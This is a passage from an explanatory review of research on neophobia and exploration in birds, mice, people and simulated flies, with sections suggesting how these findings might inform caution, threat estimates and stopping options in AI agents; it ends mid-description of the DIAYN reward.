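
The table shows how species' traits were associated with this delay, after the researchers accounted for how closely the species were related. If an interval includes zero, the data do not show a clear effect.

| Feature of the species | Change in delay (seconds) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional type of food eaten | −62 | −109 to −13 |
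| Resident instead of migratory | −136 | −275 to −6 |
| Nomadic instead of migratory | −164 | −539 to 226 |
| Thrives in places altered by people | 97 | −12 to 211 |
| Territorial all year instead of never | −81 | −310 to 141 |
| Each step towards a more open habitat | 58 | −42 to 162 |
| Each additional type of habitat used | −4 | −42 to 39 |
| Body mass (logarithm) | −5 | −67 to 51 |
| Domestication | 12 | −207 to 231 |

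By these estimates, the object delays a species that eats two types of food about three minutes longer than one that eats five. This supports Greenberg's hypothesis. The effect of diet was also clear when the researchers analysed waiting times in the two kinds of trial separately.

The effect of migration, which supports the dangerous niche hypothesis, is less certain. Migratory birds were slower to eat even without the object, and the analysis of separate waiting times did not clearly show that the object delayed them more than it delayed residents (p = 0.086). That analysis also suggested effects of habitat and domestication. But Miller and colleagues write that species using fewer habitats were more neophobic, while their published coefficient indicates the opposite. The effect of diet therefore remains the best supported.

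In most of the analyses, birds tested with other birds were more neophobic than birds tested alone, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Each bird may have been waiting for another to take the risk. About 90% of the subjects lived in zoos or laboratories, so the results may not apply fully to wild birds.

Individual birds were fairly consistent in how long they waited to eat. Repeatability, the share of all variation that comes from lasting differences between individuals, was 0.52 for waiting times with the object present. It was 0.43 without the object, which means that some birds are slow to eat anyway. For the delay caused by the object, repeatability was only 0.27 after the researchers allowed for the species' ecology. Birds do seem to differ reliably in neophobia, but less than the value of 0.52 alone would indicate.

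### One test, several names

*Novelty at second glance*, a meta-analysis of experiments with new objects, also found that individuals respond consistently, more so over short periods than long ones. However, results varied widely between studies, even of the same species, perhaps because test conditions differed in ways that were not reported.

Researchers also disagree about what to call the response. Most call it neophobia when the object is near food, but when there is no food they call it shyness or boldness, exploration or avoidance, or neophilia. A paper about "boldness" may therefore report the same measurement as one about "neophilia" but a different measurement from another paper about "boldness". *Novelty at second glance* recommends "object neophobia" for tests near food or another resource and "object neophilia" for tests in a neutral setting.

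Even with better names, it would still be unclear what tests of neophobia measure, because, as *Neophobia is not only avoidance* points out, psychologists and ecologists have obtained conflicting results with different procedures. For example, a bird may reach the food quickly because it is fearless or because it is very hungry.

Developers could repeat this confusion. If an agent opens an unfamiliar file, one team might record curiosity, another boldness and a third poor caution. A more useful label would state what the agent did and what it stood to gain, such as "opened unfamiliar files when the task did not require them". Developers could separately measure how much longer the agent takes to use a familiar tool when an unfamiliar one is beside it. Copying the control trial would also help them distinguish neophobia from general slowness.

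### How danger and experience change neophobia

Neophobia can change during an animal's life. The meta-analysis *Patterns of predator neophobia* (Crane and Ferrari, 2017) found that predation risk, social isolation and brain lesions all make animals more neophobic. Lesions had the strongest effect, so a high neophobia score does not always mean that an animal has learned its surroundings are dangerous. *An ecological framework of neophobia* (Crane, Brown and colleagues, 2019) identifies high risk and uncertainty as the main causes. The role of uncertainty makes sense because an animal that cannot tell which new things are dangerous may do best to avoid them all.

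Danger can also affect individuals of the same species differently. *Adaptive individual variation in phenological responses to perceived predation levels* describes an experiment that altered how much predation great tits perceived. Fast explorers bred relatively late when perceived predation was low and relatively early when it was high.

Experience can reduce neophobia toward particular objects without removing the fear of new ones. Greenberg gave hand-reared warblers and sparrows a random selection of objects to explore when they were fledglings. That autumn, the birds fed sooner beside those objects than beside ones they had never seen.

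Companions also affect how animals respond to new things. Miller and colleagues cite experiments in which house sparrows became less neophobic by learning from other sparrows, but took longer to approach new things when their companions were fearful.

### Fast and slow great tits

Comparing species can show which conditions tend to go with caution, but not how caution affects an individual's survival. To learn that, ecologists have to measure how cautious individual animals are and follow them in the wild. Great tits suit this work because they breed in nest boxes, where researchers can find and recognise them.

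For *Natural selection and avian personality in a fluctuating environment*, Dingemanse and his colleagues (2003) caught wild great tits and kept them overnight. The next morning they released each bird alone into a room with five artificial trees and counted its flights and hops in the first two minutes. Birds with high counts were called "fast" explorers. Repeatability ranged from 0.27 to 0.48, and estimated heritability from 0.22 to 0.41. *The Female Perspective of Personality in a Wild Songbird* reports a repeatability of 0.40 in another population, where scores rose after the first test, possibly because the room was no longer new.

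A fast explorer does not necessarily learn more. In *Personality and Information Gathering in Free-Ranging Great Tits*, van Overveld and Matthysen (2013) removed the food from feeding stations in summer and found that fast-exploring young birds checked the empty feeders less often than slow-exploring ones. A bird that rarely checks would be late to discover that the food had returned. For the same reason, the number of new places an AI agent visits per minute is a poor measure of how well it keeps track of changes.

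Dingemanse followed the birds' survival for three years. Slow males and fast females tended to survive better in the first and third years, but the pattern reversed for both sexes in the second. The second year's winter was the only one of the three with a large crop of beech seeds, an important food for the birds.

Dingemanse suggests that food shortages harm females most because males dominate them, so aggressive, fast females do better in poor winters. After a rich winter, more surviving birds compete for territories, which favours aggressive, fast males. This explanation fits the data, but he proposed it after seeing them, and one rich winter is not enough to show that beech seeds were the cause.

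*Heterogeneous selection on exploration behavior within and among West European populations* (Mouchet, Cole and colleagues, 2021) covers more than 3,500 great tits from five populations in Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain, studied for 4 to 18 years. The researchers combined each bird's survival with the number of its young that later bred locally. On average, neither fast nor slow explorers had an advantage, but one or the other often did in a particular place and year. Differences between populations accounted for 47% of the variation in selection, and differences between years that affected all the populations for 19%. The rest came from differences between woods within a population and from local changes over time. The yearly reversals Dingemanse found were therefore part of a larger pattern in which selection varied more with location than with year.

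The birds' exploration differed much less from place to place, with location and year together explaining only 4% of the variation among first-year birds. Mouchet and colleagues suggest that changing conditions and the movement of birds between populations prevent each population from adapting fully to its surroundings.

### Do bold animals die younger?

One popular theory holds that bold animals find more food and breed sooner but die younger. Moiron, Laskowski and Niemelä tested whether they die younger in *Individual differences in behaviour explain variation in survival*, a meta-analysis that counts animals as risk-prone if they are unusually bold, active, aggressive or exploratory. The preprint draws on 125 correlations from 28 datasets covering 24 species. The average correlation between risk-prone behaviour and survival was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.20, so there was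 no sign that risk-prone animals die younger. In the wild, they tended to live longer (r = 0.16).

Behaviour still mattered, because its correlations with survival were often clearly positive or clearly negative and partly cancelled out in the average. In the published version, behaviour explains 5.8% of the variation in survival, counting effects in both directions. A 2008 meta-analysis found that bold animals survived less well and exploratory animals survived better. Moiron and colleagues say the two analyses are not comparable, because the earlier one did not separate lasting differences between animals from changes in each animal's behaviour over time. The 2008 result still suggests that boldness and exploration may affect survival differently, which an average over both would hide.

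Moiron and colleagues think the result for wild animals may arise because risk-prone animals get more food and are in better condition, which could help them escape predators. If so, boldness is not safe in itself, and making a weak animal bolder might get it killed. Developers who increase an agent's novelty reward similarly make it bolder without making it any better at coping with danger.

### Caution and variety in artificial agents

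Many great tits died as natural selection shaped how the species responds to novelty, and it still did not match each population closely to its surroundings. Designers can change an agent's settings in minutes, but they have to decide what those settings should be. The bird studies suggest two approaches.

One possible counterpart is to set an agent's caution according to how dangerous its setting is. This passes the problem test if the agent works both in places where mistakes are easy to undo, such as a simulator, and in places where they are not, such as a company's live database. The component could be a hazard prior, which is the agent's expectation of how dangerous new things are before it has met any. Mathematical models of caution in mice offer ways to represent one. For the intervention test, researchers would raise the hazard prior only for the database. The agent should then become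 slower to use unfamiliar commands there, but no slower with familiar commands or in the simulator. Field studies show that animals face this problem, which makes danger-based caution a plausible counterpart, but only experiments on agents, including comparisons with mice, can show whether the component works.

The other approach is to run a population of agents with different levels of exploration. It is relevant when developers release many copies of an agent into settings where they do not know which level is best. Each copy can simply have its own weight on the novelty reward. Researchers could test this approach by checking whether a mixed population does better when conditions change than a uniform one with the same average weight.

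The great tit findings make this idea plausible but do not show that it would work. Varying selection may preserve a mixture of fast and slow birds even if the mixture does not benefit the population as a whole. In a poor winter, the fast males are more likely to die. A mixed group of agents would also include some that are too bold for their setting, and one of them could do serious damage.

Agents could gain more than great tits do from differing in how much they explore, if they share what they find. Winkler and Leisler describe dominant jackdaws that let subordinates investigate a new space before entering it themselves. A few exploratory agents could likewise investigate for many cautious ones, preferably in a copy of the system where their mistakes would do no harm. But if developers already know how dangerous each setting is, they would do better to give each agent the level of caution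 that suits its setting.

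## Laboratory experiments on how animals start, check and stop exploring

Field studies can show when caution helps an animal, but not how its brain produces that caution. In a laboratory, researchers can track every approach to a new object and switch groups of brain cells on or off to see what changes. The experiments below, most of them in mice, suggest that being drawn to something, being wary of it and giving up on it depend on partly separate mechanisms.

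### Checking a new object

Akiti and colleagues filmed their mice from above and tracked each animal's nose and tail whenever it came within 7 centimetres of the object. Every mouse started with nose-first visits, which they call "tail-behind" approaches. In a "tail-exposed" approach, the tail comes closer to the object than the nose at some point. Mice that spent a lot of time near the object on the first day usually did so on the second too (r = 0.87), so the differences between mice were not just chance.

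Akiti and colleagues used software to divide the videos into short, recurring movements, and found that a cautious approach and a cautious retreat usually went together. In one group of 17 mice, a cautious retreat followed a cautious approach 71% of the time. They infer that a mouse settles on how it will retreat before it sets out.

The researchers also tested nine mice that already knew the object but did not expect to find it in the arena. These mice also began with tail-behind approaches, but soon exposed their tails. Mice apparently check a familiar object if they did not expect it, but stay cautious for longer when the object is unfamiliar.

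### A threat signal in the tail of the striatum

Dopamine is a chemical messenger best known for its role in learning about reward, but in the tail (the rearmost part) of the striatum it seems to signal threat. Akiti and colleagues found that dopamine there rose as a mouse reached its closest point to the object and turned back. Mice with larger responses spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails. Destroying the neurons that supply this region with dopamine made mice bolder, but they still began by checking the object.

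To explain this, the researchers propose that a mouse gives a new object a default level of threat, based on how physically conspicuous the object is. During the first few visits, the mouse learns to expect this threat earlier, while it is still approaching. Its reluctance therefore grows at first, even though nothing bad has happened, and fades only if the mouse keeps visiting. If the reluctance grows past a threshold, the mouse stops visiting and gets no further evidence that the object is harmless.

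*Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts* (Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this threat signal is separate from the pursuit of reward. Thirsty mice could leave a shelter to drink in an arena with a "monster" at the far end. When a mouse crossed an invisible line, the monster charged back and forth and made a loud noise. All 24 mice crossed the line the first time, and most fled without drinking. Later that day, they increasingly turned back before reaching the line. Over the following days they drank more often but still hurried back to the shelter, which suggests that they still expected the threat but had learned to tolerate it.

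Six mice without the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum collected water normally when there was no monster. When it was present, they avoided it less than other mice did, although they had evidently noticed it, since they still ran back to the shelter quickly. A drug that raised dopamine in the region made mice avoid a small monster that most untreated mice ignored. This is strong evidence for a separate threat signal, because raising or removing it changed avoidance, and removing it left ordinary reward seeking intact.

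Two types of neuron in the region, known as D1 and D2 after their dopamine receptors, respond to dopamine in opposite ways. Mice without the D1 neurons avoided the monster less. Mice without the D2 neurons avoided it about as much as other mice on the first day but did not learn to avoid it less afterwards. Getting over a threat therefore seems to require some active process. Hokkaido University's *Beyond threat lies the reward* describes later work by Tsutsui-Kimura's group, which found that dopamine in the region also falls with repeated exposure and that this fall helps mice return to seeking rewards.

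The separation is not complete. According to *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum*, destroying the dopamine neurons that supply another part of the striatum impaired both the pursuit of distant rewards and the avoidance of a monster. Hunger can also weaken the threat signal. Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025), in *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, found that hunger suppresses dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum, which changes how mice explore a new object. A hungry mouse may therefore be bolder partly because its threat signal is weaker, and not only because it wants food more.

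### A model mouse with a bonus and a fear

Akiti and colleagues' model does not explain why even the most timid mice keep coming back. In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Tingke Shen and Peter Dayan built a model that does, and fitted it separately to each of the same 26 mice. They first sorted the mice into three groups:

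- Twelve "brave" mice switched from cautious, tail-behind visits to confident, tail-exposed ones, and later spent less time at the object.
- Five "intermediate" mice made the same switch, but their interest did not decline.
- Nine "timid" mice never made a confident visit, though they continued to make cautious ones at a lower rate.

The model mouse is either at the object or in a safe place that Shen and Dayan call the nest. Before each visit, it chooses a cautious or a confident approach. A confident approach yields more information but is more likely to be fatal if a predator appears. The real arena contained no predator, so the danger exists only in the model mouse's expectations.

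In the model, an exploration bonus draws the mouse out of the nest. The bonus comes from a pool that drains while the mouse is at the object and refills at a steady rate. When the pool is full, the mouse sets out again almost at once. After the pool has drained, the mouse waits in the nest until the bonus again exceeds the expected harm from danger. The draining is a form of satiation, the weakening of a drive once it is satisfied. The refilling explains why mice return to an object that has never given them anything, since the object may have changed after their last visit.

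The second part of the model is the mouse's hazard prior, its initial expectation of danger. A visit lasts two, three or four steps, and the mouse expects the chance of detection to rise with each one. If θ₂ is the chance of detection by the second step, and θ₃ is the chance at the third step for a mouse that has escaped notice until then, the total risk of a three-step visit is

h(3) = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃)

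The risk returns to its starting level once the mouse is back in the nest, so several short visits can be safer than one long visit. This is why the model mouse keeps retreating.

### Ten safe visits

The mouse does not know θ₂ or θ₃ exactly, so the model represents its uncertainty about each with a Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. The mouse behaves as if it had already made *a* + *b* visits, of which *a* ended badly and *b* ended safely, so its estimate of the danger is *a* / (*a* + *b*). Each safe visit adds 1 to *b*.

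Suppose two mice both begin with an estimate of 0.2, but one holds it loosely and the other firmly.

| Prior | Estimate at first | After 10 safe visits | Safe visits needed to reach 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.20 | 0.07 | 10 |
| Beta(10, 40) | 0.20 | 0.17 | 100 |

These mice start with the same estimate of the danger, but after ten visits one is far less worried than the other. In Shen and Dayan's fits, the brave mice had flexible priors, like the mouse in the first row, and expected the danger to rise only gently during a long visit. The timid mice had inflexible priors and expected it to rise steeply.

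### The worst fifth of outcomes

The model mouse can also be cautious because of how it weighs possible outcomes. Shen and Dayan use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average outcome within the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 1 the mouse considers every outcome and is risk-neutral, while a lower α makes it focus on the worst outcomes.

Suppose an approach is worth +1 with a probability of 0.9 and −5 with a probability of 0.1. Its average value is

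(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −5) = 0.4

so a risk-neutral mouse should make the approach. A mouse with α = 0.2 looks only at the worst fifth of cases. Half of that fifth consists of the bad outcome and the other half of the good one, so the average is

[(0.1 × −5) + (0.1 × 1)] / 0.2 = −2

and the mouse should stay away. Both mice agree about how likely the danger is and how bad it would be. At these odds, any mouse with α below 0.6 would refuse.

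### Visits too short to learn from

Caution can prevent an animal from finding out that it has nothing to fear. Suppose a mouse starts with θ₂ at 0.2, an estimate it is unsure of, and θ₃ at 0.3. It puts the risk of a three-step visit at 0.44 and decides to leave after two steps. Ten safe two-step visits reduce θ₂ to 0.07, which lowers the estimated risk of three steps to 0.35. More two-step visits can't lower that risk below 0.3, because they never test the third step. If the mouse won't accept a risk of 0.3, it never takes the third step and so never learns that it is safe.

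Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. In their fitted model, timid mice also lose interest too early, because the exploration bonus runs down before their inflexible priors have shifted much. The model predicts that even these mice would eventually visit confidently, though perhaps after a very long time, because each safe visit slightly lowers the estimated danger. In Akiti and colleagues' model, by contrast, a mouse that has begun to avoid the object can keep avoiding it indefinitely. Watching timid mice for much longer would help decide between the two models. Shen and Dayan also expect that a mouse would learn faster if it were forced to stay near the object.

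### Why the two sources of caution look alike

Shen and Dayan could not tell whether a timid mouse had a pessimistic prior or a low α. The example above shows why. If the danger has probability p, and p is no larger than α, the approach is worth

1 − 6p / α

Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 therefore has exactly the same effect as doubling p. A mouse that puts the danger at 0.1 and considers only the worst half of outcomes values the approach at −0.2, as does a mouse that puts the danger at 0.2 and considers every outcome. The match is less exact in the full model, which has several steps, but a lower α could still compensate for a more optimistic prior in its fits.

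Shen and Dayan could reproduce the full range of behaviour by varying the priors alone, with every mouse neutral towards risk. Varying α alone was not enough, because it cannot make a mouse accept three steps but refuse four. The hazard prior therefore explains most of the behaviour in this model, and CVaR may be unnecessary.

An object with a small, real risk would also test the difference better than a harmless one, because the effect of a prior fades with experience while the effect of α does not. Suppose one approach in ten really did carry a penalty of 5. With enough experience, a mouse that had merely been pessimistic would learn the true odds and start approaching, whereas a mouse with α at 0.5 would learn the same odds and still stay away.

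A close fit between the model and the data is also weak evidence that mice make these calculations, because Shen and Dayan fitted nine adjustable parameters for each mouse to only four or five summary figures. In the paper's published reviews, one reviewer argued that the model was still only a hypothesis, since simpler processes might produce the same behaviour. The fitted α was higher for mice that already knew the object than for brave mice that did not, which would be surprising if α were a stable trait. The model also cannot produce visits that get shorter over time, although some of the mice made them.

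### Persevering, exploring and disengaging

The model mouse stays in its nest only until the bonus refills. Real mice may also have a distinct state in which they stop pursuing things. Ahmadlou, Shirazi and colleagues (2025), in *A subcortical switchboard for perseverative, exploratory and disengaged states*, looked for such a state by giving mice 20 small, unfamiliar objects for two minutes. A statistical model sorted the animals' actions into three states. In the perseverative state, a mouse bit, held or carried one or a few objects for a long time. In the exploratory state, it moved quickly from object to object, mostly sniffing. In the disengaged state, it sat or walked about without touching anything. Untreated mice spent roughly a third of the time in each state.

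The researchers then used light to activate or suppress three types of neuron in the median raphe, a small region of the brainstem. About 60% of the neurons there release GABA, which inhibits other cells, about 25% release glutamate, which excites them, and 5–10% release serotonin. The median raphe lies close to the dorsal raphe, which affects how long young and adult mice persist at a water port.

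| Type of neuron | When activated | When suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| GABA | No clear change in time spent in each state, but shorter handling and more switching | Almost constant perseveration |
| Glutamate | More exploration, less perseveration | No clear change |
| Serotonin | No clear change | More disengagement, less perseveration |

The effects extended beyond new objects. Hungry mice learned that one arm of a T-shaped maze always contained food. When Ahmadlou and colleagues moved the food to the other arm and suppressed the GABA neurons, the mice returned to the old arm more often than untreated mice did. When the food stayed in its usual place, activating either the GABA or the glutamate neurons made mice choose the empty arm more often.

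In a maze with two arms, however, an animal that stops persevering has only one other place to go. The researchers therefore gave thirsty mice several ports to poke with their noses, only one of which delivered water. Activating the glutamate neurons drew the mice to the ports without water, but activating the GABA neurons did not. Making an animal less persistent is evidently different from giving it an urge to explore. Mice still explored when the researchers suppressed the glutamate neurons, though, so exploration does not depend on those neurons alone.

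Strong perseveration can also override fear. Mice normally approach an object that smells of fox urine only a few times, and often flee from it. With the GABA neurons suppressed, they approached it repeatedly and even picked it up, which untreated mice never did.

The serotonin results are the best evidence that disengagement is a separate state. When the researchers suppressed serotonin neurons, thirsty mice completed fewer rounds of the water task, although their basic movement was normal. Activating the neurons did not make mice work harder, so their activity is necessary for engagement but not sufficient. Input from the lateral habenula, a region associated with disappointment and low mood, weakened the neurons' response to new objects and, like suppression, made mice disengage.

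Disengagement differs from boredom, at least as people experience it. *Boredom and curiosity* (Seiler and Dan, 2024) likens boredom to hunger, because it pushes people away from situations that offer little information, while curiosity pulls them towards particular sources of it. A bored animal should therefore look for something else to do, but the disengaged mice had 20 new objects within reach and left them alone.

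The number of states is partly the researchers' choice. They set the statistical model to three states, and when they allowed four, it split disengagement into two. Most of the treated groups also had only four to eight mice. Even so, two seconds of light changed what a mouse was doing, so the neurons influence moment-to-moment choices as well as average behavior over a session.

### Is dopamine a novelty bonus?

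The serotonin neurons responded strongly the first time a mouse handled an object closely, but not later, so they are one possible source of a novelty signal. Most theories attribute this signal to dopamine. In 2002, Sham Kakade and Dayan proposed that dopamine neurons respond to new things because new things might be rewarding. Designers who give AI agents a novelty bonus make a similar assumption.

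Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, worked out how such a signal might guide choice. In their model, D1 and D2 neurons together learn the average reward from each option and how widely its rewards vary. Leaving out random noise, and with k as a constant, the value of an option is

value = average reward + k × dopamine × spread of rewards

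The spread of payouts alone would be a poor guide to exploration. A slot machine with erratic payouts stays erratic however often someone plays it, so a bonus based on spread would never end. A brief burst of dopamine that shrinks as the option becomes familiar solves this problem, because the bonus shrinks with it.

In simulated gambling tasks, strategies based on the model did better overall than the alternatives Wang and colleagues tested. The researchers also checked the model against recordings of dopamine neurons and against people's choices, and it described those choices about as well as more abstract models do. The study shows that dopamine could work as a novelty bonus, but not that it does, because the researchers didn't alter the signal to see whether exploration changed.

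Other evidence is less favourable to the idea that dopamine acts as a novelty bonus. Akiti and colleagues cite recordings in which the dopamine neurons supplying the ventral striatum, the part most closely linked to reward, did not, as a population, respond to new stimuli. Work on monkeys found that some dopamine neurons respond to novelty only when it helps the animal to seek information about reward. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine does respond to new objects, but mice without dopamine there spend more time near them, whereas losing a novelty bonus should make them spend less.

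### Company and courage

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Converging dopamine pathways onto basolateral amygdala neurons encode exploration decisions* that mice explore more when they have company. Petrova (2026) describes the tests in *Dopamine pathways explain why companionship encourages risk-taking*. Mice that had received mild shocks in one chamber mostly avoided it when alone but entered it more often when a cage mate was present. Company had the same effect when the danger was a toy snake that clamped onto their tails or a chemical from fox urine.

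Meeting the companion beforehand also worked, even when the mice then explored alone. A lone mouse can't copy a companion or share the task of watching for danger, so the meeting must have changed something in the mouse itself.

That change appears to involve the firing pattern of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, deep in the brain. In lone mice, these neurons fired in bursts that grew larger as the animal neared danger. With a companion present, the bursts shrank and the neurons fired at a higher, steadier rate. When the researchers artificially imposed steady firing, lone mice explored as though they had company, and imposing bursts made accompanied mice avoid the danger.

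Zheng and colleagues traced the two effects to separate routes that end on the same neurons in the amygdala, which helps the brain evaluate threats. Bursts promote avoidance by acting directly on the amygdala through D1 receptors, while steady firing promotes exploration through D2 receptors in the prefrontal cortex.

Brief dopamine bursts therefore encourage exploration in Wang and colleagues' model but discourage it in this experiment. Both could be right, since the model concerns the striatum and the experiment concerns the amygdala. Because dopamine's effect depends on where and how it is released, a designer cannot copy "the dopamine signal" as a single number to add to the reward.

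The experiment is also better evidence about risk than about novelty, because a mouse that has received shocks in a chamber already knows the place. Company might have made the danger seem less likely or the worst outcome count for less, and as with the timid mice, the behaviour alone cannot show which. Company also does not always make animals bolder. Most analyses in the ManyBirds study found more neophobia in birds tested together, and teenagers' responses to peers depend on what they think the peers expect.

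### Keeping a separate estimate of threat

Based on the monster experiments, a threat estimate is the strongest candidate for copying in AI agents. An agent that can do irreversible damage faces the same problem as the mouse. The agent would store this estimate of harm separately from its expected reward and novelty bonus. Unlike a fixed risk penalty, the estimate could fall as the agent gathered evidence of safety.

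Based on the mouse experiments, deleting the estimate in the intervention test should make the agent bolder where there is danger without changing its performance where there is none. If performance falls everywhere, the estimate also had another function.

Shen and Dayan's model mouse already has a separate threat estimate, and changing the estimate's prior changes when the mouse becomes confident. But the predator is imaginary, so the simulations cannot show that the prior protects the mouse from anything. A separate threat estimate is therefore a plausible counterpart in AI agents.

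The models also suggest a risk in setting only the average of the prior and not how quickly it should change. If the prior changes too slowly, an agent could keep avoiding a useful tool long after the evidence shows that the tool is safe.

### Looking first and backing off

A mouse's staged approach combines a cautious first look with repeated retreats, and the first look is useful to more AI agents than the retreats are. A software agent, for example, can read an unfamiliar script before running it, which reveals less than running it but risks much less. In the model, the mouse retreats because the danger grows while it stays and resets when it leaves. A robot working near an overheating machine might have good reason to back away and return, but closing and reopening a file does not make it any safer.

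The component would use the threat estimate to choose between a cautious and a full version of each action. Raising the estimate should make the agent take more cautious looks before its first full action, not simply slow it down. The model mouse behaves this way, but with only one object and an imaginary predator, so this counterpart is also only plausible.

An agent that only reads scripts also risks self-censoring, because it may never learn which ones are safe to run. Developers can make the agent run the script in an isolated copy of the system, a remedy that is hard to provide for a wild animal. This works like forcing a timid mouse to stay near the object, but without the danger.

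### Knowing when to stop

Disengagement would be useful to an agent that can run out of worthwhile things to do while its actions still cost money or carry risk. If its novelty reward were reduced, it would keep acting and spend more of its time on whatever else earned reward, just as a mouse that stops exploring may persevere instead. An agent that must act until its steps run out cannot disengage.

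The component would therefore need an option to stop, whose value the agent compares with the value of continuing. Raising the value of stopping should make the agent stop sooner without making it explore more. Suppressing the serotonin neurons had roughly this effect in mice, though it also reduced perseveration. The experiments did not test artificial agents, so disengagement in mice is at most a plausible counterpart to this option.

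The thirsty mice abandoned a task that was still giving them water. An agent that valued stopping too highly could likewise leave useful work unfinished.

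## Comparing how people, flies and algorithms explore

The mouse experiments identify neurons that change how an animal explores, but programs have no such neurons, so behaviour is easier to compare. If people and programs do the same task, researchers can count the same things in both, such as how often each returns to a place where it learns nothing. They can also fit the same model to each person's and program's choices and see which parameters differ.

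Researchers can also use programs to check the method, because the designers know what the programs contain. If fitting a model to a program's behavior indicates a habit that is not in its code, the same finding about a person is less trustworthy.

### Fifty random pictures

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built the equivalent of a noisy television for people. Participants saw a picture above three disks and clicked a disk to see another picture. The pictures represented 58 places in a hidden maze and three goals.

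Six of the places formed a path towards the goals. At each, one disk led forward, another led to a pair of traps whose only exit was back to the start of the path, and the third usually did nothing. At the fourth place, however, the third disk brought up one of 50 other pictures at random. From any of those, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two brought up another random picture.

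Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew the three goals paid 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers had made two of the goals almost impossible to reach, so everyone kept arriving at the same one. The prize at that goal was chosen at random for each participant. After the first success, someone who had won 2 francs had a reason to keep looking for a better goal, while someone who had won 4 francs did not. Anyone who remembered the path could return to the goal in at most six clicks.

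The analysis covered 57 people, of whom 21 found the 2-franc prize, 19 the 3-franc prize and 17 the 4-franc prize. During the first search, they learned to avoid the traps but spent a growing share of their time among the random pictures. In the four later searches, people with smaller prizes took longer and spent a larger share of their time in the random region. The 2-franc group's searches did not get shorter from one round to the next, although by then its members could have worked out how the random region behaved. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting it.

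Many of these participants had learned the path. When the researchers later asked them to draw the connections between pictures, 30 of the 57 drew all of it correctly. About 28% also linked the path to the one random picture included in the test. Half of those people had never made that jump, so they seem to have understood that the disk could lead to any of the random pictures.

The researchers excluded four people who took more than three times as many actions as their group's average, because they regarded this as a sign of inattention. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group. Extreme exploration would look the same as inattention here, so excluding them may make people seem less prone to the trap than they are.

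### Why novelty fitted best

To find out what drew people back, Modirshanechi and colleagues wrote four programs that differed only in their intrinsic reward, which was novelty, surprise, information gain or nothing. Each program learned two values for every action: Q_ext, the prize money it could expect to follow, and Q_int, the intrinsic reward it could expect to follow. It then chose an action with a probability proportional to

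exp(w_ext × Q_ext + w_int × Q_int)

where w_ext and w_int are weights. The two drives stay separate until the moment of choice, whereas most novelty-driven agents add the two rewards together before they learn anything. After the first success, the weights could differ between the three prize groups.

Suppose that at the fourth place on the path the forward disk has a money value of 3 and a novelty value of 1, while the random disk has a money value of 1 and a novelty value of 4. If w_ext is 1 and w_int is 0.2, a program choosing between these two disks goes forward about 80% of the time. If w_int rises to 1, the program goes forward 27% of the time.

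The researchers fitted each program to two-thirds of the participants, then calculated the probability it gave to the choices of the remaining third. They repeated this until they had tested the programs on everyone. A program that had only adapted to the quirks of one set of people would do badly on the others. Novelty best explained most participants' choices, followed by information gain, and novelty also came first within each prize group. When the researchers simulated the fitted programs, the novelty-seeking one came closest to people on 43 measures of behaviour.

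A model can do much better than its rival in such a comparison and still predict poorly. Suppose one model gives each of a person's choices a probability of 0.50, and a rival gives each a probability of 0.45. Over 100 choices, the first model makes the whole sequence about 38,000 times more probable, even though it gives each choice only a 50% chance. In this experiment, the novelty-seeking program predicted the next click correctly a little over 40% of the time in the first search and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

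The program had 27 adjustable settings, and the researchers regard it more as a summary of thousands of actions than as a theory of how people think. The task also didn't explicitly penalize people for using more time or clicks. If each click had cost money, people might have left the random pictures sooner.

### Are people immune to noisy televisions?

The experiment shows that the noisy-TV problem can affect people, although researchers had long believed that it did not, since people soon tire of watching static. Participants brought up each picture themselves and every picture was distinct, so the experiment does not show that people will watch static. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare bringing up the pictures to changing channels or scrolling through short videos, and Burda and colleagues' artificial television worked in much the same way.

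The 4-franc group provides the clearest evidence, since its members had nothing to gain by searching. The 2-franc group knew that better prizes existed, and the random region was a reasonable place to look at first. The researchers accept that this group was right to keep searching, but conclude that it spent too long on the random pictures. The evidence from the 4-franc group is also the most limited, because it comes from only some of the group's 17 members. All 57 people reached the goal five times, so the pictures only delayed them.

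Other experiments suggest that the kind of noise matters. In the studies by Wong, Poli and their colleagues, people tended to avoid whatever was hardest to predict. But *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* (Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people overvalued new options. Participants could choose a familiar option that gave a reward half the time or a new one from a set that gave a reward only a fifth of the time. They chose the new one in more than 40% of trials. People may be most vulnerable to noise when each random outcome is something new that might prove useful, and less so when it is merely unpredictable.

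### Twenty rewards for a simulated fly

Researchers can compare internal activity as well as choices. In 2023 Brezovec and colleagues published brain recordings from nine fruit flies walking on a floating ball in the dark. The flies turned left and right although they had no reward and nothing to see. Activity in one brain region weakly predicted the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds in advance.

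Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, looked for an intrinsic reward that would make a simulated fly behave the same way. Ten times a second, the program controlling the fly chose to walk forward, turn gently or sharply to either side, stop, or groom. Fixed controllers converted each choice into leg movements. The researchers trained the program separately with each of 20 intrinsic rewards, in arenas with obstacles and smells, then tested it on a virtual ball without sight or smell. Seven of the rewards were forms of curiosity, such as prediction error and learning progress. Three encouraged the agent to experience a wide variety of states, and ten encouraged it to influence its surroundings or develop distinct skills.

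The best match came from a method called DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need". At the start of each training episode, the agent receives one of 50 numbered skills at random. A second network estimates which skill it is from what the agent senses, and the reward is

log q + log 50

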